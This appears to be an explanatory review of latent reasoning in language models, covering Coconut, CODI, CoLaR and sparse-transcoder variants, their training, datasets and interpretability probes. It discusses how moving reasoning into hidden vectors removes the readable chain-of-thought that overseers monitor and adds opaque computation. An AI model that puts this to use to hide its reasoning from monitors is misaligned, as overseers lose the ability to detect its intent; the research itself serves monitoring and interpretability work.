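# Sparse transcoders as the reasoning step in language models: replacing written chain-of-thought with latent trajectories

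## What is chain-of-thought, and why would anyone replace it?

Chain-of-thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers. In latent reasoning, the model instead reasons in vectors (lists of numbers) that go back into the model without becoming words. This shortens the reasoning but leaves no text to read. *Beyond Dense States* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial remedy called Latent Sparse Transcoder Reasoning (LSTR). A small network called a sparse transcoder computes each vector, using only a limited number of its numbered components, or features, at each step. An experimenter can see which features were active, switch one off and see what happens to the answer. Almost all the direct evidence about LSTR comes from this paper, whose main experiments use a model of about one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

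### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a vector the model learned in training. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector at every position in the text. A position's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. GPT-2 Medium, a small, older model that researchers still use for experiments of this kind, has 24 layers.

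Within a layer, attention moves information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each position's hidden state. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then adds up the corresponding values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. Earlier keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them. A new token then needs computation only at its own position, though still through every layer.

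At the top layer, the model turns the last hidden state *h* into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, write this step as softmax(*Wh*), where *W* is a matrix with one row per token and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software picks a token, appends its embedding to the input and runs the model again, without passing *h* itself to the next run. *Tyler* (2026), another paper on latent reasoning, writes this loop as *x*ₜ₊₁ = [*x*ₜ ; emb(*a*ₜ)], where *x*ₜ is the current input and emb(*a*ₜ) is the embedding of the chosen token *a*ₜ.

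### What a written step adds

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) uses a problem in which Tom buys some games for $200, they triple in value, and he sells 40% of them. The problem asks how much he sold them for. A model with written chain-of-thought produces 200 × 3 = 600, then 600 × 0.4 = 240. When it starts the second multiplication, "600" is already in the input, like any number in the question, so the bottom layer can begin from it.

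If the model has to answer at once, it must do both multiplications in a single pass through its layers, the second in later layers than the first. Attention doesn't remove this limit, because layer 5 at a new position can use what layer 4 produced at earlier positions, but not what layer 20 produced there. If the model arrives at 600 in layer 20, only the layers above can use it. The model can only get that result back to the lower layers by writing it as a token.

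Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this observation into a measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can carry out between one interpretable point and the next. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, they calculate an upper bound of 4,490 operations at its maximum input length. A model that writes out its reasoning runs one forward pass per token, so its total serial computation grows with the length of the text, but the unreadable computation between two tokens is still limited to one pass.

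Writing out intermediate steps can greatly improve accuracy. Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium to multiply pairs of five-digit numbers. It got 2% right when it answered directly and 100% when it wrote out the partial products first. On grade-school word problems the figures were 17% and 44%. The researchers also reached 96% on the multiplications without any written steps, by training networks of the same depth to imitate the hidden states of a model that did write them. A 24-layer network can therefore do much better than 2% without written steps, so part of their benefit is that they make the task easier to learn.

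### Two reasons to stop writing

One reason to replace written chain-of-thought is the time and computation it takes. Every written token requires a full pass through the model, and the passes must run in sequence because each needs the token before it. On grade-school problems, Deng and colleagues found that GPT-2 with written reasoning ran at 0.08 times the speed of the same model answering directly. Hao and colleagues, whose model wrote terser reasoning, measured 0.26 seconds per problem with written steps, 0.03 without them, and 0.09 with their latent method. Newer models write far more than these did. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) mention thousands of tokens per query in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, and *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions tens of thousands. Hao and colleagues argue that most reasoning tokens only keep the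 prose fluent, yet each gets nearly the same amount of computation as the few that are critical to the solution.

A latent step takes no less computation than a written token, since both require a full pass through the model. Latent reasoning therefore saves computation only if it uses fewer steps, as Wang and colleagues say of LSTR. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* reports that existing methods typically use around ten latent steps. Comparing that with tens of thousands of written tokens overstates the saving, however, because the written solutions replaced in the arithmetic experiments of both Hao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues are only about 25 tokens long.

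The other reason is that putting each reasoning step into words loses information. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on latent reasoning in chess, explains that a hidden state may represent several plausible next steps, or a real ambiguity about which is right, and that reducing it to a single word discards the rest. According to *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025), a token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, at 16 bits each, takes up 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as much.

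The 2,700 ratio should be discounted because the 40,960 bits are the vector's storage size, and nobody has shown that later layers can distinguish anywhere near the number of states those bits could encode. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a more careful formula. One token from a vocabulary of *V* entries carries at most log₂*V* bits. One latent vector carries at most *d* × log₂*B* bits, where *d* is the number of coordinates that effectively carry information and *B* is the number of distinguishable values in each. With a vocabulary of 32,768, a token carries at most 15 bits, while a vector with eight such coordinates and four distinguishable values in each could carry 16. A latent vector can therefore plausibly hold more than a token, but how much more has to be measured.

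"Lost" also slightly overstates the problem, because later positions can still attend to the keys and values stored at every layer, which preserve much of what the model computed. Writing out the reasoning narrows the path from the top layer back to the bottom to a single token at each step, and latent reasoning widens that path.

### The readable record disappears

Deng and colleagues list the loss of transparency among the limitations of their method, and they show how it can happen. They first trained part of their system to predict the tokens of the written steps, so they could translate its internal choices into text such as "4\*2=8". They then trained the whole system only to produce correct answers. Accuracy roughly doubled, but the same translation now produced strings of unrelated words.

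This is a serious drawback for people who want to supervise AI systems. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from large AI companies, independent institutes and universities argued for reading models' written reasoning to catch an intent to misbehave, and called the opportunity fragile. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists a move to latent reasoning among the changes that could end this opportunity.

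Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate how much unreadable computation the change adds. For the ordinary transformer described above, with *L* layers, *T* tokens and vectors of width *D*, opaque serial depth grows as *L*(log *T* + log *D*). With a latent chain of *n* steps, it grows as *nL*(log *T* + log *D*), because no readable token interrupts the chain. Ten latent steps therefore give about ten times the opaque depth.

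This calculation assumes that nobody can interpret the latent vectors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adopt that assumption for the sake of the analysis but call the question unclear. LSTR is in effect an attempt to make the vectors interpretable. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count a point in the computation as readable only if its outputs are tokens or similar units that got their meaning from pre-training on human-understandable material. They explicitly exclude sums of token embeddings. LSTR trains its latent vectors to match scaled versions of such sums, so it would count as opaque by their standard however clear its features were.

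### Terms for testing hidden reasoning

Faithfulness is how closely a stated or decoded account of the reasoning matches the process that produced the answer. If a model writes out both multiplications for Tom's games but actually recalled the answer, 240, from a nearly identical training problem, its account is unfaithful.

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its visible or decoded reasoning. A model that writes "the answer key gives 240" before doing any sums is easy to catch cheating, even if the rest of its text is a poor guide to what it computed. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* treats monitorability as a concrete alternative to faithfulness and measures two parts of it, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Brown-Cohen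 and colleagues describe more behavioural tests, in which a classifier reads the reasoning and predicts whether someone altered the prompt, which steps the model took, or some property of the final response.

Hidden vectors give researchers no text to start from, so they intervene on the model instead. Ablation means removing a component to see how the output changes. For example, researchers can set one feature to zero while the model works on the problem about Tom's games, then check whether it still answers 240. Activation patching means copying an internal value from one run of the model into another to test what that value causes. Suppose Tom pays 300 dollars in a second run, so that the tripled value is 900 and the answer is 360. If copying one hidden vector from the second run into the first changes the answer from 240 to 360, that vector carried the tripled value, or something that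 determines it.

Vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, compares a hidden vector with the model's word vectors and lists the tokens it most resembles. If "600" tops the list at the first latent step, that step probably holds the result of the first multiplication. This is weaker evidence than the other two methods give, because a vector can resemble "600" even if no later layer uses that information.

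### Two datasets

Much of the research on latent reasoning uses the same few sets of problems, and their peculiarities affect what the results mean.

GSM8K-Aug is a large set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Deng and colleagues made it because their method needed far more examples than the roughly 7,000 training problems in the original GSM8K. They prompted GPT-4 80,000 times, each time showing it five random GSM8K problems and asking for five new ones. About 379,000 problems remained after they removed malformed ones and those whose worked steps did not lead to the stated answer. Hao and colleagues use a version with 385,620 training problems and the 1,319 test problems from the original GSM8K.

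The reasoning in the version used for latent models consists only of equations. In one problem, a man cuts his grass to 2 inches, lets it grow half an inch a month until it reaches 4 inches, and pays 100 dollars per cut. The question is how much he pays in a year. The full reference solution is 4−2=2, 2/.5=4, 12/4=3, 100\*3=300. The prose has already been removed, so a latent method has less left to cut than it would in ordinary written reasoning. The format also makes hidden steps unusually easy to check, since each one has a definite number that an investigator can look for.

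ProsQA is a test of category membership that Hao and colleagues designed to require search. It uses invented words so that general knowledge doesn't help. One problem states that Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus and every brimpus is a lempus, mixes these statements with many others, and asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The statements form a graph whose arrows run from each individual or category to the categories that contain it. Only the right answer can be reached by following arrows from the individual. The average graph has 23 nodes and 36 arrows, and the shortest path to the answer is 3.8 arrows long on average. Many arrows don't lead to the answer, so a solver that commits to one early may reach a dead end. The set has 17,886 training problems and 500 test problems, each with two options, so guessing scores about 50%.

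Wang and colleagues train LSTR mainly on GSM8K-Aug and report no results on ProsQA. ProsQA matters here because Hao and colleagues use it to support their claim that a latent vector can keep several lines of reasoning open at once.

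## How can a language model reason in hidden states instead of words?

Most latent reasoning methods share one loop. The model reads the prompt and produces a hidden state at the last position. Instead of picking a token, the software passes that hidden state through a function *g* and appends the result to the input, as if it were the embedding of a new token. It does this *K* times and then returns to ordinary text generation for the answer. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write the loop as two equations:

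*h*ₜ = *F*(*E*(*x*), *e*₁, …, *e*ₜ), taken at the last position

*e*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*h*ₜ)

*E*(*x*) stands for the embeddings of the prompt, *F* for the model's stack of layers, and *e*₁ to *e*ₜ for the latent vectors so far. At *t* = 0 there are no latent vectors yet, so the model reads only the prompt. The answer tokens depend on the prompt and on all *K* latent vectors.

If the first pass on the problem about Tom's games reaches 600, the vector *e*₁ can carry that result back to the bottom layer, just as a written token would. But the two equations don't make the model put 600 into *e*₁. When a model learns to write its reasoning, the training text supplies the correct next token at every position, but no dataset lists the correct latent vectors. A method has to choose both *g* and a training signal that gives the vectors useful content. *CODI* (Shen, Yan et al., 2025) considers the training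 signal the harder problem.

Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, reuse hidden states by running some of the same layers several times at one position before producing a token. This makes the network deeper without making the sequence longer. The loop above instead adds a new position for each latent vector, and later positions can attend to it. *SIM-CoT* (2025), a paper on training latent steps, classes looping as a change of architecture, separate from methods that generate latent vectors one after another. LSTR is a method of the second kind.

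### Gradual removal

The method in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) has no latent steps, but it provides a useful training signal. It first trains a model to write out its reasoning, then deletes that reasoning from the training examples a few tokens at a time, starting from the left. The paper's example is 12 × 34, with the digits of every number reversed because this makes the results easier to predict. The model first learns to write 8 4 + 0 6 3 (48 plus 360) and then the answer, 8 0 4 (408). At the next stage the first 8 is gone, so the model must go straight from the question to 4 + 0 6 3. After six deletions only the answer is left.

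After *s* deletions, the training minimises −log *P*(*y*, *z*ₛ₊₁, …, *zₘ* | *x*), where *x* is the question, *z*₁ to *zₘ* are the reasoning tokens and *y* is the answer. Each deletion changes this loss abruptly, which made training unstable. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights, keeps running statistics about past gradients, and these go out of date when the loss changes. Deng and his co-authors reset them after every deletion. About 2% of the time they also deleted more tokens than the schedule required, so that the model had some training on the next stage before it began. Accuracy on seven-digit multiplication fell when they left out either measure, deleted from the right instead of the left, or removed 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of eight.

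GPT-2 Small trained this way got 99% of nine-digit multiplications right, a task that takes 246 tokens of written reasoning. It ran 11 times as fast as the model with written steps. The same model trained only on answers got none of the multiplications right. But all the computation has to fit into a single pass, and with eleven-digit numbers the model could no longer learn to do every step internally. On grade-school word problems, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was much less accurate than with written reasoning.

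### Coconut

Hao and colleagues' method, Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), combines gradual removal with the latent loop, which restores the extra passes. Its *g* leaves the hidden state unchanged, so *e*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ. This is possible because a hidden state has as many coordinates as a token embedding, and because the model's final normalisation layer keeps the hidden state from growing too large. One special marker opens the latent part of the sequence and another closes it.

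The training runs in stages. The solution to the lawn-mowing problem has four equations, beginning with 4−2=2, and the model first learns to write all of them. In the next stage, two latent vectors replace 4−2=2, and the model writes the other three equations and the answer. By the third such stage, six vectors replace the first three equations. The last stage keeps the six vectors and removes all the remaining equations, however many there are, so the model writes only the answer.

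The loss covers only the text that comes after the latent vectors. Hao and colleagues stress that this trains each vector to help the model predict the later text, not to encode the equation it replaced. A vector may therefore come to hold something more useful than the written step, but we can't assume that the first two vectors mean "4−2=2".

This freedom makes training slow. With written reasoning, the whole text is known in advance, so the model can train on every position in one parallel pass. In Coconut, each latent vector depends on the one before it, so *n* latent vectors require *n* + 1 passes in sequence. The model also needs the stages to learn to use the latent vectors. When Hao and colleagues put all the vectors in place from the start, the model did no better on arithmetic than one that answered directly.

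They tried ending latent reasoning either with a small classifier that predicted from each vector whether to stop or after a fixed number of steps. Both worked about equally well, so they used a fixed number.

### CODI

Shen and colleagues blame the stages for part of the remaining gap between Coconut and written reasoning, because a model that forgets something at one stage carries the error into the next. Their method, CODI, has no stages and trains one model on two tasks at the same time. Its *g* is a two-layer network followed by a normalisation step.

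In the teacher task, the model reads the question and learns to write the reasoning and the answer. In the student task, it reads the same question, produces six latent vectors and learns to give the answer. Both tasks introduce the answer with "The answer is:", and by the colon the teacher has attended to all the written reasoning. A third term in the loss measures the difference between the teacher's and the student's hidden states at that colon, in every layer, and training changes the student's states to reduce this difference.

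Shen and colleagues support the choice of the colon with an approximate derivation in which written reasoning adds a separate term to the hidden state at the colon. If this holds, the student can learn to add the same term. The derivation leaves out the softmax in attention, which means that more weight on one position leaves less for the others, so it motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works.

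They also removed the last equation of each written solution from the training data. Otherwise, if a solution ended in 100×3=300, the teacher could copy 300 from that equation, and its hidden state at the colon would not need to reflect the rest of the reasoning. With GPT-2, removing the equation raised accuracy on the grade-school problems from 31.7% to 43.7%.

In the same experiments, when Shen and colleagues removed the small network and fed the hidden state back unchanged, accuracy fell only to 42.5%. When they removed the term that aligns student and teacher, it fell to 24.5%. In this method at least, the training signal matters far more than the exact form of *g*. This is mildly encouraging for LSTR, which mainly changes *g*, though replacing *g* with a deliberately restricted network, as LSTR does, is different from removing a helpful one.

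CODI supervises the latent vectors only through their effect at the colon and on the answer. The training signal for the first vector must pass back through six or more steps, and Shen and colleagues expect this to become a bigger problem with longer chains.

### CoLaR

CoLaR (Compressed Latent Reasoning) gives every latent step its own target. In *Think Silently, Think Fast*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) build each target by merging the embeddings of several consecutive tokens from the written solution into one vector. The number of tokens per vector is the compression ratio, *r*. LSTR trains on the same kind of target, so the information in its latent steps also depends on what the merging preserves.

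In one example, a set of 7 spoons costs 21 dollars, and the task is to find the cost of 5 spoons. The written solution is 21/7=3, 5×3=15. The trained model produced seven latent vectors for this problem at *r* = 2 and three at *r* = 5.

If *u*₁ to *uᵣ* are the embeddings of the tokens in a block, the target is

*e* = (*u*₁ + … + *uᵣ*) / √*r*

CoLaR divides the sum of *r* token embeddings by √*r*, rather than by *r* as an average would, to keep merged vectors at the scale of ordinary embeddings. Suppose that each coordinate of an embedding varies around zero with variance σ², and that the embeddings of different tokens are uncorrelated. The sum of *r* embeddings then has variance *r*σ². Dividing by *r* reduces this to σ²/*r*, so merged vectors would shrink as the blocks got longer. Dividing by √*r* brings the variance back to σ². In Llama-3.2-1B, the backbone for most of the experiments, the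 standard deviation of the embeddings is about 0.02. For a block of four tokens, the sum has a standard deviation of about 0.04, the average 0.01 and the CoLaR target 0.02. A constant scale is useful because the backbone was pretrained on vectors of that size and a single CoLaR model has to work at several values of *r*. When Tan and colleagues used averages instead, mean accuracy over four arithmetic test sets fell by 3.4 percentage points at *r* = 5 and 2.2 at *r* = 2.

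The correction is only approximate. If a block contains the same token twice, the copies add up fully and the result is √2 times the normal size. Merging also discards the order of the tokens within a block. At *r* = 3, the blocks "12 / 4" and "4 / 12" have the same target, although one equals 3 and the other 1/3. Each token also becomes harder to identify as blocks grow. For uncorrelated embeddings of equal length, the cosine similarity between the target and each of its tokens is 1/√*r*, which is 0.71 at *r* = 2 and 0.45 at *r* = 5. Tan and colleagues could still recover the whole calculation in the spoon problem at *r* = 2 by looking up the embeddings most similar to the latent vectors, but this is a single example.

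At each training step, the software draws *r* at random between 1 and 5, merges the solution accordingly, and gives the model the question, the merged vectors and the answer. One of two losses trains the backbone to read merged vectors by having it predict tokens from the next block as well as the answer. Each block contains several correct tokens, but the model's output layer gives only one probability distribution, so the software picks one of the block's tokens at random as the label. Over many examples, the model learns to spread probability across the block's tokens. Training without these block labels lowered mean accuracy by 1.6 points at *r* = 5 and 0.6 at *r* = 2.

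The other loss trains *g*, which Tan and colleagues call the latent head. This small three-layer network takes the current hidden state and predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the next merged vector. The next input is μ + σε, where ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The same question can therefore lead to different latent trajectories, whereas in Coconut and CODI it always leads to the same one.

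Tan and colleagues tried two versions of this loss. The first is the ordinary negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, (*e* − μ)²/2σ² + log σ for each coordinate, leaving out a constant. It is lowest when σ² equals the typical squared error, so the spread grows where the next vector is hard to predict. This version fitted simple arithmetic poorly. For those problems they used the expected squared error of the sampled vector, minus α times the entropy of the distribution. Up to a constant, that comes to

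(μ − *e*)² + σ² − α log σ

For a given α, this is lowest at σ² = α/2 for every problem. So on grade-school arithmetic, the best spread is a preset noise level that doesn't reflect how unsure the model is of a particular step. The noise also added little accuracy there. A latent head that predicted a single vector scored only 0.4 points lower at *r* = 5 and 0.6 points lower at *r* = 2.

Because the merged targets come from known text, CoLaR can train on all positions in parallel, which Coconut and CODI can't. As a result, the model receives the true merged vectors in training but its own predictions when it solves a new problem. A model that reasons in words faces the same mismatch, but choosing a token rounds a slightly wrong hidden state to an exact embedding, while a latent vector carries its error into the next step.

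In use, the prompt specifies the ratio *r*, and the model produces latent vectors until its output layer predicts the end of the reasoning. A model trained at ratios of 1, 3, 5 and 7 also worked at 2, 4 and 6. CoLaR performs badly at fractional ratios such as 1.5 and at ratios above the largest used in training.

### Reinforcement learning on latent steps

Training on merged solutions teaches a model to imitate them. Because CoLaR can sample different trajectories, Tan and colleagues could add an optional second stage that trains the model on the results of its own attempts. For each question, the model samples eight latent trajectories with their answers. Each trajectory scores 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The software subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes trajectories with above-average scores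 more likely and the others less likely.

Training averages the update for each trajectory over its steps, so a short correct trajectory gets more credit per step than a long correct one, and a short wrong one gets a larger penalty per step. On MATH, a set of harder problems, the number of latent steps first rose from about 40 to 60 as accuracy improved, then fell to about 20. With a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, this stage raised test accuracy from 8.9% to 14.3% and cut the average trajectory from 57 steps to 10. Without the averaging, accuracy reached nearly the same level, but every trajectory grew to the limit of 128 steps.

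The reasoning is much shorter, but the same Qwen model scored higher with written reasoning, reaching 23.5% with about 209 tokens. The gap was smaller for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 52.4% on a 500-problem subset of MATH when reasoning in hidden states, against 54.6% with written steps. On the science questions of GPQA, it scored slightly higher with hidden states, at 37.5% against 35.7%.

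### How one vector could hold several paths

A CoLaR target combines consecutive tokens from one solution, whereas Hao and colleagues claim that a Coconut vector can combine alternative next steps. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible in a simplified setting.

Their task is the graph search behind ProsQA, without the sentences. Let *V*ₜ be the set of nodes within *t* arrows of the start, |*V*ₜ| the number of nodes in it, and *u*ᵥ the embedding of node *v*. Zhu and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer whose latent vector after *t* steps is

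*e*ₜ = (sum of *u*ᵥ over all *v* in *V*ₜ) / √|*V*ₜ|

The square root has the same purpose as in CoLaR, since it keeps the vector at a constant length.

Suppose Tom is a terpus and also a gorpus, every terpus is a brimpus, every brimpus is a lempus, and nothing follows from being a gorpus. The first latent vector is the sum of the embeddings for Tom, terpus and gorpus, divided by √3. The second adds brimpus and the third adds lempus. The model never has to choose between terpus and gorpus. At the end it compares the vector with the two candidate answers, lempus and scrompus. Lempus scores 1/√5, or about 0.45, and scrompus, which can't be derived from the facts about Tom, scores 0.

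At each step, the first layer copies the two ends of every arrow to one position, so that the position represents the whole arrow. In the second layer, attention compares the current latent vector with each arrow's starting node. If that node is already in the sum, the match is strong and attention adds the node at the arrow's other end. A final operation removes small coefficients, which are noise, and makes the rest equal. Following every available arrow at once is called breadth-first search.

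The number of latent steps only has to exceed the graph's diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between its nodes. The best method that Zhu and colleagues cite for a fixed-depth transformer that writes its steps takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes. Nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many steps, and Zhu and colleagues leave that question to future work.

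The proof also assumes that all token embeddings are exactly perpendicular, which requires at least as many dimensions as tokens. Real language models have many times more tokens than dimensions, so their embeddings overlap and a long sum would be noisier. Each node in the proof is a single token. Zhu and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so the theorem shows that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyzes training, again in a simplified two-layer model on graph problems. In that analysis, the measure of how strongly the model follows nearby arrows stays bounded during training, which keeps the model from giving too much weight to one branch.

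The theorem also doesn't establish whether a vector can keep track of separate candidate paths in arithmetic. To extend a set of reachable nodes, the model applies the same operation to every member and merges the results, and it doesn't need to remember which path led where. In arithmetic, if one candidate path has reached 600 and another 80, the next operation may differ between them, so the model has to keep each result attached to its own path.

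Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model that solved a subset of ProsQA almost perfectly, and its latent vectors resembled such sums. But Aswal and colleagues found similar search-like patterns in models without the latent loop.

### Where the methods stand in 2026

Most of this research still uses small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 4 billion. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a wider range of methods on three models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer.

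Li and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether CoLaR outperforms CODI. Tan and colleagues had reported only 13.3% for CODI on GSM8K-Aug, but they used their own reimplementation because the original code wasn't available. Shen and colleagues report 55.6% with a Llama model of the same size. Li and colleagues measure 53.9% for CODI and 42.2% for CoLaR at *r* = 2, and CODI is also ahead on their other two models. CoLaR also depends heavily on the backbone, reaching only 11% with GPT-2. Li and colleagues are promoting a competing method built on CODI's design, but their figure for CODI is close to the original, which suggests that the 13.3% came from a failed reimplementation.

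Li and colleagues also describe two ways in which latent vectors collapse when training doesn't supervise the intermediate steps: the vectors at odd and even positions fall into two alternating groups, or the last few vectors become almost identical. *SIM-CoT* counters this with a second network, used only during training, that matches each latent vector to one written step. Li and colleagues consider one-to-one matching too rigid, since solutions vary in length while the number of latent vectors is fixed. They compare latent vectors and written tokens through a shared set of learned reference vectors, so one latent vector can correspond to several tokens and vice versa.

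The best of these methods slightly outperforms written reasoning on GPT-2 but does worse than it on the larger Llama model. Collapse also matters for interpretation, because six nearly identical vectors in a latent trajectory can't hold six different steps of a calculation, even if the final answer is right.

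## What do ordinary latent steps contain, and does the model use them?

LSTR would add little if researchers could already interpret ordinary latent vectors. In small models that do arithmetic, vocabulary projection already lets them read much of the calculation. It is harder to tell whether the model uses what they read, since the model may get the same numbers directly from the prompt. Even so, *The Weight of Silence* notes that many researchers treat latent vectors as a scratchpad that the model uses.

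### Reading a calculation from the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI models with six latent steps, using GPT-2 Small and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as backbones. In one of their test problems, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. The task is to find how long she spent solving 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The reference solution is 10×3=30, 5×8=40, 30+40=70.

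Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly. In the table, state 0 comes from the marker that opens the latent part, and the model produces state 6 after reading the last latent vector. Most of the solution appears near the top of the projected token lists:

| Hidden state | Numbers from the solution | Part of the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 (second), 10 (third) | inputs to 10×3 |
| 1 | 30 (first) | result of 10×3 |
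| 3 | 5 (second), 8 (third) | inputs to 5×8 |
| 4 | 40 (first) | result of 5×8 |
| 5 | 30 (second) | input to 30+40 |
| 6 | 70 (first) | result of 30+40 |

The lists also contain numbers that the solution doesn't use, such as 20 and 300 at state 1. They rarely include operators, so a reader has to infer that the model multiplied 10 by 3.

To test this on more than a thousand problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program that works backwards from the answer. For Carmen's problem, it looks for 30 and 40 before the 70, then for 10 and 3 before the 30, and for 5 and 8 before the 40. A number counts only if it is among the top ten tokens at its position.

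For Coconut on GPT-2, the program found the dataset's own solution in the vectors for 54% of correct answers. The figure rose to 65% when other valid solutions also counted, and to 93% when the vectors no longer had to contain inputs given in the question. The other three models reached 65% to 71% under this looser rule, but only 8% to 17% when the vectors had to contain the inputs too. Their vectors mostly hold intermediate results, not whole equations.

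As a check, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. Even the best of five such solutions was found only 2% to 8% of the time, so the top-ten lists don't fit just any calculation. A harder check would use wrong solutions built from the same problem's numbers, which are more likely to appear by accident. When the model answered wrong, the program still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. In those cases, the vectors encoded a wrong solution more strongly.

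Longer solutions are harder to find. On GPT-2, the share found fell from 99% for two-step problems to 38% for five-step ones with Coconut, and from 85% to 20% with CODI. Some of these failures come from the search method. In a problem about crabs, the reference solution computes 36+40=76 and then 76+46=122, but the model seems to have added all three numbers at once, so the program looked for a 76 that the model didn't need.

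### Checking a calculation without the answer key

Someone monitoring a model usually has no reference solution to look for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a method that starts from the vectors. It takes the highest-ranked whole number at each position as the result of a step, and then lists the sums, differences, products and quotients that could have produced it from numbers in the question or at earlier positions.

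In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. The number 17 appears at one position. Because the question also contains a 10, the program finds two explanations for the 17, 22−5 and 5+22−10. To choose between them, it changes a number in the question and runs the model again. If the model computed 22−5, changing the 22 to 30 should turn the 17 into 25, while changing the 10 should have no effect. Over three such edits, 22−5 predicted the new number every time and 5+22−10 only once.

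The program then links the steps into a full calculation, here 22−5=17, 22+17=39 and 39×10=390. On 460 problems with suitable numbers, it found a full calculation for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 when each step had to pass one of three checks, and for 67% when each had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, so a missing calculation suggests that the answer may be wrong.

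This is better evidence than a single projection, because it shows that the number in the vector depends on the question in the expected way. It doesn't show that the answer depends on that number. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that it does, and they describe the recovered calculations as plausible hypotheses.

### Taking the latent steps away

A more direct test is to remove the latent steps and see whether the answer changes. Aswal and colleagues did this with several models built on GPT-2 Small. Two of them are controls, which each lack one suspected cause but otherwise match the model under study. The pause-token model goes through Coconut's training stages, but instead of a latent loop that feeds vectors back, it gets learned tokens that are the same for every problem. The mixed-stage model keeps the loop, but 30% of the time it trains on examples from other stages. The table gives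 accuracy in percent on ProsQA, the category puzzles that require search, and on grade-school arithmetic.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, steps removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause tokens, no loop | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

On ProsQA, Coconut doesn't need its latent steps. The pause-token model comes close to Coconut there, even though it feeds nothing from one pass into the next. On arithmetic, Coconut is about 9 points ahead of the pause-token model and loses most of its accuracy without the latent steps.

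The mixed-stage model does better on arithmetic when its latent steps are removed. A likely reason is that it kept seeing first-stage examples in training, which have no latent vectors and spell out every equation, so it may simply write the equations when the vectors are gone. Its score of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of a model trained on written reasoning. If this explanation is right, removing the steps made the model solve the problem in a different way, and the result is weak evidence of what the latent steps did when they were present.

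Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the same difference between tasks when they ended latent reasoning early. On ProsQA and PrOntoQA, a similar but easier set of true-or-false puzzles, their latent models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps as with six. On arithmetic, GPT-2 with Coconut settled on its final answer after 69% of its latent steps on average, and Llama with Coconut after 23%.

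They also replaced each latent vector with the average vector for its position over many problems. This keeps what the vectors have in common and removes what is specific to one problem. Accuracy on the logic puzzles changed by at most 0.2 points. On arithmetic it fell by 25 to 32 points in three of the models, but by only 5.8 points in Coconut on Llama, which normally scores 35.7%. The backwards search had found a valid calculation behind roughly two-thirds of that model's correct answers. Most of those answers evidently didn't need the calculation the vectors held.

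### Extra computation or better training?

Even when a model depends on its latent steps, they may not make it more capable. Latent models train on written solutions, while the models that answer directly usually train only on questions and answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed this difference by training each model to work in three modes: answering directly, writing out the reasoning, or using latent steps.

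On ProsQA, a separately trained GPT-2 scored 76% when it answered directly and 98% with Coconut. In the three-mode model, direct answers and latent steps both scored 94.2%. Across the logic puzzles, using latent steps instead of answering directly never changed accuracy by more than 0.4 points, so Coconut's advantage on these puzzles seems to come from its training.

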